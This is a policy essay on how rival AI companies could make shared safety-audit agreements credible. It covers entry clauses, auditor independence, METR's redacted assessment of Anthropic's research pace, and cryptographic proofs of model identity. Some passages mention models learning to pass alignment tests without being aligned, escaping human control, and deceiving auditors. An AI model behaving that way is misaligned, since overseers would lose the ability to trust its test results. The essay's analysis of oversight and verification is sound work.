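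The students faced nearly the same odds as the four companies with t = 1. A student who expects everyone else to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 over 1 only if there is at least an even chance that all of them choose 7. In a group of 15, the student would need to be about 95% sure that each of the others will choose 7.

Six companies are a much smaller group, and Crawford observes that people tend to risk the highest effort only when few others are involved. Executives can also talk to one another, sign in public and watch what their rivals do before spending much, none of which the students could do. Economists disagree about how common such failures are outside this kind of experiment. The results are evidence that doubt alone can make a good agreement fail, but weaker evidence that this agreement will fail.

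Judging by the rounds with free effort, more companies would probably accept audits if a government or a pooled fund paid the auditors. But the students went back to the lowest effort as soon as they had to pay again, so companies might not be willing to pay for audits themselves after a year or two of subsidies.

### Entry clauses

Under an entry clause, an agreement takes effect only once a stated set of companies has joined. Suppose audits begin only after all four companies have signed. A company that signs gets 3 if the others sign too. If any of them refuses, no audits begin and the signer gets 0 instead of −2, so it no longer risks being the only company audited.

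The clause also removes the reward for refusing. A company that refuses while the other three sign would normally get t, but under the clause its refusal cancels their audits too, so it gets 0. Signing can bring 3 and never brings less than refusing. This holds whether t is 1, 4 or higher, so the clause makes joining the better choice even for companies that would otherwise be in a prisoner's dilemma.

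The clause offers no protection once the audits begin. With t = 4, a company that has joined can still gain by leaving later or by hiding work from its auditor.

Requiring every company on the list to sign also gives each one a veto. A company that dislikes audits can prevent the others' as well as its own. Even a company that likes the agreement can threaten not to sign unless the others accept shorter audits or wider redactions. No company is audited until the last one signs.

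Governments have accepted these drawbacks many times. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of countries to ratify them before they take effect. The minimum is usually well short of every country. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation*, ask why countries that expect to be tempted to free-ride would accept this constraint. In their model of treaty-making as a three-stage game, the countries settle on a minimum that some of them meet exactly. Those members stay in because the treaty would lapse if any of them stayed out, while the remaining countries benefit from outside.

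The threshold for an agreement to take effect can depend on the members' share of an activity as well as their number. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of those chemicals. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once companies with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training had joined. No small company could then block it alone, though the largest still could.

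The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals between members and outsiders, so that countries lost trade by staying out. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) found that linking trade to a shared benefit can at best turn the problem of getting countries to join into a coordination game, in which countries still need to expect one another to join.

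In the four-company example, suppose that large customers buy only from participants, and that a company loses 2 if it stays out while the other three accept. With t = 4, refusing now earns 2, less than the 3 from accepting, and the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game. But if nobody else has joined, customers have no participants to prefer, so a company that expects its rivals to refuse still does best to refuse. Linking sales to participation would therefore work well alongside an entry clause. The clause gets the companies in together, and the threat of lost customers gives them a reason to stay.

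### When some audits are better than none

Auditing only three of the four companies still reduces the risk of accidents, although the example so far has treated three audits as worthless. If any of the four could cause a disaster that damages them all, each audit removes part of the danger, even if other companies refuse. The example's assumption is close to the truth for easing the pressure to race, since three companies can't slow down while the fourth pushes ahead.

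Suppose instead that each company's audit is worth 1.25 to every company, including those that refuse. Four audits are then still worth 5 to each, and an audit still costs 2. Leaving aside any gain in time, the payoffs are:

| Companies that accept | Each participant gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3 | – |

Two companies are now enough for an agreement to benefit both, and every extra participant helps. A company that goes ahead alone loses 0.75 instead of 2.

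If audits do some good on their own, full participation matters less, but companies have more reason to leave the work to others. A company loses 2 from its own audit and gets back 1.25, so it always does better outside the agreement, however many others have joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma even though outsiders gain no time.

If the entry clause required three signatures, three companies would stay in the agreement, because each knows it would get 0 instead of 1.75 if it didn't sign. The fourth would stay out and get 3.75, like the outsiders in the model of Carraro and colleagues. Each of the four would like to be that company, so they could waste months waiting for one another to sign. A clause requiring all four signatures would give everyone 3 if they all signed, but if one refused, the others would lose all the benefit they could have had from three audits.

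An audit may also bring private rewards that do not depend on what rivals do, such as more trust from customers, more interest from recruits or lower insurance premiums. If these are worth 1, the net cost of an audit in the original example falls from 2 to 1. With t = 1, a company needs to be only 63% sure that each rival will accept, down from 79%. With t = 4, a private reward above 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the reward is above 2, each company accepts an audit regardless of what the others do, so they need no agreement.

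Some private rewards for accepting audits would shrink as more companies joined. A recruit cannot choose Anthropic over OpenAI for its embedded evaluators if both companies have them on the same terms. An insurer's discount should shrink less, because it depends on the company's own risk. Once most companies have auditors, customers may begin to wonder about the one that does not, so refusing would hurt the last company more than it hurt the first.

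These are reasons not to put the whole agreement under one entry clause. Companies could immediately accept scrutiny that adds little burden or brings enough benefit to justify it, such as evaluators who work alongside the developers. They could keep the clause for terms that hurt a company only if it accepts them alone, mainly a duty to wait for the auditor's verdict before a release.

### Going first

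Amodei's case for acting alone, the "race to the top", depends on a company benefiting from its own responsible practices. He says customers and the media, as well as recruits, sometimes push other companies to match such a practice. He thinks people underestimate these "market-like forces" because nobody directs them, and he compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He also acknowledges that the leading company has the most power to raise other companies' standards, but that by staying in the lead it speeds up the whole field.

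In the assurance game, a company that goes first also makes the choice easier for those that follow. With t = 1, a company that can see one rival's auditors at work needs to be only about 71% sure that each of the other two will accept. A company that can see two rivals' auditors at work needs to be 50% sure that the last will accept. The last company knows that the other three have accepted, so it chooses a payoff of 3 over a payoff of 1. If all four understand this, the first can go ahead with some confidence.

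In the prisoner's dilemma, the last company gets a payoff of 4 if it refuses audits, instead of 3 if it accepts them. Its rivals can predict this, so they refuse too, and the company that accepted first gets −2.

The events of 12 September 2026 give some support to the hopeful version. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed Amodei's essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Of the three, only Altman also promised to match Anthropic on evaluators.

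Besides Anthropic's example, the other companies faced pressure from members of Congress, who were demanding action on AI weeks before the midterm elections. Berkowitz suggests that a public commitment to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown. OpenAI's later programme gave most of its assessors narrower access than Altman had promised. A rival may follow the first company in name but choose a cheaper audit, which gives the others less reassurance.

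David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that companies are free to act alone. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence if they do not want to. He said they should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline them. He added that if they did not slow down by themselves, everyone would know their appeal had been a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

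Sacks has a good point that a company that says it wants scrutiny can get it immediately. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to bring in METR. But his reliance on liability assumes that being careful is already in a company's own interest. That is plausible for faults that hurt paying customers, who can sue or leave, but much less so for a catastrophe that harms millions of strangers, because the damages would exceed anything the company could pay. His advice to the two companies also works only if no third company is close behind them, and two other large developers had endorsed Amodei's essay that same day.

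The case against acting alone comes mostly from the debate about pauses. Felstead argues that one company's pause would achieve little, citing Anthropic's view that it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider process for deciding what to do. If the least careful developers caught up in the meantime, everyone could be less safe. He also points to a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

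The 2023 pause letter may have failed for another reason. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. A company that held that view would have kept going even if all its rivals had offered to stop, so the letter's failure is weak evidence of whether companies would match one another once they agreed on the danger.

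A company gives up far more by pausing than by accepting an audit. Anthropic offered to pause only if others did, but accepted embedded evaluators without any condition. The more an audit would hold up a company's work, as a pause does, the stronger the argument for waiting until other companies agree to it too.

### Who has to be in

No agreement could include every AI developer in the world, and none has to. A company outside the agreement matters if it is close enough to take the lead in the time participants lose, or if its models are capable enough for an accident to harm everyone. Anthropic's description of a meaningful pause, quoted by Felstead, requires "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". An audit agreement could require less, but its participants would still have to decide where the frontier ends.

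Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where executives agreed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The Accord had no entry clause, so it could go ahead without them. If it had included one that named every large company at the lunch, either company could have stopped it. Neither has made any promise under the Accord, which matters more the closer their models come to the leading ones.

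Smaller developers complain instead that audits cost them a larger share of their revenue. A thorough audit takes months of staff time even at a modest company, so the cost does not fall in proportion to revenue. Small companies also fear that only large ones will be able to get official approval. In August 2026 the US government agreed with leading companies on a voluntary review of frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) found that smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would move to "government-approved" products from the dominant firms. A shared auditing agreement could have the same effect if buyers treated participation as a licence.

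Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting regulation that would shut out its competitors. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that the company tries hard to design proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". An agreement can follow that principle by exempting developers below some level of computing power or ability. This would spare small companies the cost of audits, and the audited companies would lose very little, since a developer two years behind cannot overtake them during a six-week audit.

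A threshold of this kind would also stay current longer than a list of names. In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate the cycle of scientific and engineering experiments. Nolan reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, was an investor and would supply computing power for at least the first year. An agreement that named the leading companies in July would have left Discovery Loop out however fast it grew, while a rule about computing power or ability would include it once it came near the frontier.

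Open-weight developers, which publish a model's weights so that anyone can run or change it, are harder to include. An auditor can examine such a model before release, but afterwards nobody can recall it, and users can remove the safeguards that the auditor approved. An audit therefore gives rivals much less assurance about an open model than about a closed one. Some developers may also see little value in restraint. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a split in the industry over whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. A company that believes in spreading it may not think universal audits are worth 5, or even 2, in which case no assurance about its rivals would persuade it to join.

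Many of the open-weight models that worry Washington are Chinese. Nolan names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers whose releases are "uncomfortably close to the American frontier", although the August review appears to exclude open-weight models. Amodei accepts that Chinese competition limits what companies in democracies can do by themselves. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers before the Chinese projects would pull ahead.

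An audit's design determines how much of the American companies' lead over Chinese developers it uses up. If evaluators watch the work as it happens, the audit uses up almost none. If a company holds back each finished model for six weeks but keeps training the next, its products reach the market six weeks late but its research does not slow down. If it cannot start a new model until the auditor has cleared the last one, four generations of models in a year would add up to 24 weeks of delay, while a Chinese developer outside the agreement would have none. American companies can therefore agree on the lighter kinds of audit among themselves. The heaviest would last only as long as their lead did, unless Chinese developers accepted something similar.

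## When can rivals rely on one another's audits?

In the four-company example, each company gains 5 if all of them accept audits and the audits work fully. If the audits deliver only a fraction r of that benefit, because auditors miss faults or leave too much out of their reports, each company gets 5r − 2 when all accept, while a company that refuses alone still gets t. With t = 1, accepting is worthwhile only if r is at least 0.6. Between 0.4 and 0.6 the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and below 0.4 the audits leave every company worse off even if all accept. At r = 0.8 the agreement can still hold, but a company has to be 87% sure that each rival will accept, compared with 79% when r = 1.

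A competitor needs more from an audit than the public does. Suppose companies A and B each promise not to let AI agents change training code until an outsider has tested the systems that monitor those agents. In March, A's auditor reports that the risks at A are low. B cannot tell from the report whether A kept its promise, whether B's own auditor would have reached the same verdict, or whether the verdict still holds in June. To keep its own promise, B needs a recent finding about that specific promise, measured the same way at both companies. It also needs reason to believe the auditor and to expect A to act on an unfavorable finding.

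### Five minimum conditions

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out what they consider the least that embedded evaluation needs to be credible:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and pay them nothing that depends on the findings.
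2. Each company brings in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact a report only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
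4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after a bad report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories want standards that make such conditions routine, and cite AEF-1, which sets terms for outside evaluations, as an example. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early users of AEF-1. People from all three signed the letter in a personal capacity, and evaluators would benefit from guaranteed funding and access. Still, any reader of an audit would want most of the conditions.

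The two programmes with named evaluators meet the conditions only in part:

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No payment; METR controls its conclusions | Transluce takes no payment; Goodfire also helps OpenAI improve its models |
| Several evaluators | Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio | Four organisations, mostly with different tasks |
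| Openness | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce cannot publish results on internal models |
| No retaliation | Unclear, though METR has its own funding | Unclear |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and staff for each task |

A company could meet all five conditions and its rivals could still learn little from its audits. The conditions don't require auditors at different companies to run the same tests or report at the same time, and they don't specify what a company must do after a bad result.

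### Choosing and paying the auditor

Each signatory of the Accord picks its own auditor, so a company that fears a bad report can look for a lenient auditor, a practice known as auditor shopping. Without bribing anyone, it can ask several candidates how they would approach the work and choose the one with the mildest plan. It can also decline to rehire a strict auditor, and other auditors will notice if it does.

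Rivals gain from several auditors only if the company cannot choose among their reports. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any one auditor would miss 30% of the time, and that three auditors work independently. If the company can read all three drafts and publish whichever it likes, it will have a clean report to show whenever at least one auditor misses the fault. That happens 66% of the time, compared with 30% for a single auditor. If all three must publish, the fault escapes notice only when all three miss it, about 3% of the time. For several audits to help, the auditors also have to look at the same thing. Anthropic and OpenAI have each brought in several organisations, but mostly for different jobs, so one will seldom catch what another has missed.

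A third party, such as a government institute or a standards body, could assign the auditors from an approved list. A company could then no longer reward lenient auditors by hiring them again. But the list would need more than two or three names, and few organisations have the skill to judge a frontier model. A company that worries about leaks would also resist giving an auditor it didn't choose free access to its offices. It might agree if it could reject one candidate over a stated conflict of interest.

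Rivals may also doubt an audit because of who pays for it. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluations, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. A month after announcing the partnership, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may well meet that standard, since it is large enough to survive losing one client. But a rival would still wonder how readily Accenture would publish findings that damaged a billion-dollar partnership.

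Under pooled funding, participants would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and the fund would pay the auditors. A company could then no longer punish an auditor by withholding a fee, but it could still refuse to let the auditor back in. That refusal is the greater threat to a nonprofit such as METR, which takes no money from AI companies but can do little without their consent. Pooled funding therefore works best when a third party also assigns the auditors, so that no company controls both an auditor's income and its access.

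### What the auditor can see

According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), METR has nearly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment staff. This comes close to meeting the fifth condition. At OpenAI, access depends on the task, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

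A clean result from METR would give OpenAI's rivals information only about the training run METR had examined. But a narrow scope makes audits easier to compare. OpenAI has published in advance the four claims that Apollo Research will test, so Anthropic's competitors could ask for an audit of the same claims at their own companies and compare the results. General verdicts from two auditors who had each chosen what to investigate would be much harder to compare, however much those auditors had seen.

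### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November shows how much a competitor can learn from an auditor with wide access. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which would matter to any agreement about the pace of development.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a month longer than the embedding pledge had existed. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with company staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models free of charge, mostly to analyse the data.

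*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The data covered unreleased models, but METR neither asked for nor received the chance to test them for this assessment. It had tested an early version of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, in separate work before that model's release.

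Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

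METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence, since a person can set up experiments much faster and still have to wait for the results.

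The assessors also found a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. No outsider could have found this discrepancy by testing a finished model, and a competitor would want an auditor to look for discrepancies of this kind.

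### Comparing one audit with another

Suppose each company had agreed not to improve its models at more than 1.5 times its historical rate. By METR's main estimate, 1.9, Anthropic would have broken the agreement. But when METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4, which would have put Anthropic within the limit. METR suggested that the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A company accused on the basis of one estimate would defend itself with the other. The companies would therefore have to agree before the audit on how to calculate the rate, including which index, starting date and models to use.

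Even two audits by METR may not be comparable. At Anthropic it studied the speed of research, while at OpenAI it is looking for misbehaviour in a training run, so neither company can use these studies to compare itself with the other on either question. METR's spring pilot made comparison easier because METR asked all four companies about the same risk over the same four weeks.

Several groups have started to write common standards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators in July. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects this kind of agreement to make evaluations easier to compare. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use outsiders to check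 both a model's capabilities and the measures that reduce its risks, but they do so "where appropriate", and each company decides when that is.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. Companies seldom make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that evidence about risk should be public, because nobody can develop good standards from judgments they cannot inspect.

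Her objection applies fully to a verdict such as "this model is unlikely to deceive its developers". It applies much less to simpler questions, such as whether a company tested its monitoring before a certain date or how much computing power it used in a training run. A first shared standard could cover these, giving rivals reliable answers while researchers work on the harder questions.

### Who controls the report

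In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A third person, who knew of earlier dealings, said the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

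In response, Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR could publish without its approval. The negotiations were already under way, so the story may not have influenced that decision.

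Dropping the veto matters a great deal to competitors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company with a veto could publish the favourable reviews and block the others. Its rivals would then see only favourable reviews, even if every reviewer was honest.

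Anthropic still has a say over some of METR's work. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR then approved the final text. A reader who had heard that METR publishes freely could easily have mistaken this summary for the same kind of document as the assessment from four days earlier.

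For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. The redactions removed most of METR's best evidence, and METR could not clearly describe some of them without revealing what it had agreed to hide. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

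Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds. A British parliamentary committee later asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

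The company has a good reason for the redactions. If Anthropic has found a way to improve its models twice as fast, publishing the method would help everyone else speed up, which a pacing agreement is meant to prevent. The letter's third condition also allows these redactions, because they protect critical intellectual property. But they keep the evidence from the companies that a shared auditing agreement has to reassure.

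Deeper access seems to bring heavier redaction. In the spring pilot, METR found that the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the report. Jurkovic and colleagues, who worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, had nothing redacted. The November team saw far more but could show readers a smaller share of it. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but a company has little reason to redact an audit when the auditor has seen none of its secrets.

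Competitors can rely on an audit without seeing the evidence if the question has a definite answer. For example, an auditor can confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed limit without revealing how the company ran it. METR's November question was much harder. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it. In such a case, a rival would want a second expert to read the same material. A government institute could do this under strict secrecy and tell the other participants whether the evidence supports the auditor's conclusion. METR played a similar role for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when it read Anthropic's unredacted report and assessed what the company planned to leave out of the public version.

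Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so, explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, and list the questions it could not assess. Competitors could infer a good deal from repeated refusals, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

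### Findings that arrive too late

METR finished its Anthropic assessment on 29 October and published it a week later. Other reports have taken much longer. The spring pilot report appeared on 19 May, about nine weeks after the period it covered ended on 16 March. The summary of METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 described observations from 23 September but came out on 9 November. METR's review of the research section in Anthropic's August risk report covered the models of 15 July and appeared sixteen weeks later.

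If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, the company now makes about as much progress on well-specified tasks in sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two. A competitor that waits sixteen weeks for evidence may be relying on a verdict about models that Anthropic's staff no longer use. Some of the delay comes from checking facts and negotiating redactions, which rivals should not want auditors to skip. The auditor could send a short notice within days, saying only whether the company has kept each of its promises, and publish the reasons later.

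### After a bad result

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared too late for anyone to act on that warning in July, and in November Anthropic's rivals had no agreed response to it.

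In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the company had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to automate it fully. It still agreed with the overall conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests of the model.

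METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised people to read the original, so competitors could see what the auditor had thought before the company responded. That is a good practice for a shared agreement. But a company loses little by correcting a document, so this case is weak evidence of what a company would do if an auditor told it to delay a valuable model.

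Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. Each company decided for itself how much to slow down and for how long. A competitor deciding whether to match such a step would want to know those terms beforehand. Participants could agree, for example, that if an auditor finds a company's monitoring system inadequate, the company will stop using the monitored agents for certain kinds of work until the auditor has tested a repair. That test would matter to rivals as much as the original audit.

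### Relying on METR

METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its independence matters to every company that might rely on its reports. Its continuing need for access is a stronger reason for concern than its old, indirect connection to Anthropic. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, for which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in 2022. At the time, one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives was married to a co-founder of Anthropic.

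METR's published work gives some evidence both for and against the view that Anthropic has captured it. METR has criticised Anthropic's analysis, contradicted the impression left by the company's public estimate and revealed the extent of the redactions, all of which a captured auditor would have avoided. But in both of its reviews of Anthropic's case on automated research, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. That may well be correct, but OpenAI cannot tell from these reviews how METR would behave if it believed that Anthropic was about to do something catastrophic and the company disagreed.

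The other objection is that METR is too small. If it repeated its November assessment at all six signatories of the Accord at once, it would need about fifteen full-time staff for that work alone. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford them. Finding people with the right skills may be harder, especially if companies bar evaluators from working at two of them at the same time. METR would then need a separate team for each company, and only its managers could compare the teams' findings.

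METR has also had security problems. It disclosed that, earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key to the account it uses to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

Even a larger and better protected METR should not be the only auditor. If its methods missed a certain kind of deception, they would miss it at every company, and all the participants would become less cautious at once. Using a different auditor at each company would avoid that shared mistake but make the results harder to compare. Participants could get much of the benefit of both approaches if every auditor ran the same core tests and also had the time and access to look for problems those tests do not cover.

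## How can an auditor know that nothing was left out?

Even an honest and skilled auditor can judge only what it has seen. Suppose company A's auditor reports that A's newest model poses little risk. Before company B relies on that report, it needs to know four things:

1. The model that the auditor examined is the one that A uses.
2. A declared every model, training run and internal use of AI that its promises cover.
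3. The model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests.
4. The result still holds after A changes the model.

Auditors can check a model's identity fairly well, and cryptographers are improving the methods. Auditors are much less able to find undeclared work, meaning models, training runs or internal uses of AI that a company does not show them. This is a serious weakness in an agreement between rivals, because a company that wanted to cheat would gain most by hiding its fastest or riskiest work from the auditor.

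### Is it the same model?

Company A may accidentally send its auditor a version from a few weeks before release, or a test setup with stricter filters than the public product. To catch the wrong version, the auditor can compute a fingerprint of the weights it tested, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model on A's servers. If the auditor cannot access those servers, it can compare statistical patterns in the two models' answers, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, though this comparison can miss a difference that affects only a small share of answers.

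In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that can show an outsider which model produced an answer. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help to check whether companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. They work in four steps:

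1. The company publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights.
2. The model answers a request in the normal way.
3. The company computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer.
4. The person who made the request checks the proof on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

Companies that keep their weights private need proofs that don't reveal them. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system without this protection and estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

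Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the commitment took about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One Nvidia H100 AI chip then proved about 110 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. Proving an answer used 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it.

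Such proofs take a lot of computing time, but that time is falling quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that before FlashProve, researchers had proved this model's output only once, and needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, says that work over the past two years has made it increasingly plausible that real-time proofs for frontier models will be possible in the coming years.

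An auditor also does not need a proof of every answer. Suppose that 1% of A's answers came from a different model. If the auditor picks 300 answers at random and asks for proofs, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them came from the other model. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The auditor has to pick the answers after A has given them, so that A cannot know in advance which ones it will have to prove.

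FlashProve is still far from ready for this job. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), while an AI agent that works for hours processes far more. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal proof of security and the running code all match.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, makes the more basic objection that FlashProve proves the output of a simplified model that calculates in whole numbers. Companies run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. The two results can diverge over a long answer, and then an honest company cannot produce a proof. An auditor who treated every missing proof as cheating would raise false alarms. FlashProve also does not cover hidden instructions or hidden reasoning, though the same weights can behave very differently under different instructions.

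Song offers a competing system that tolerates rounding errors and checks random samples of the calculation. It fits real AI services better, but Song has demonstrated complete proofs only on small models. Proving an answer from the smallest model took about 100 times as long as generating it.

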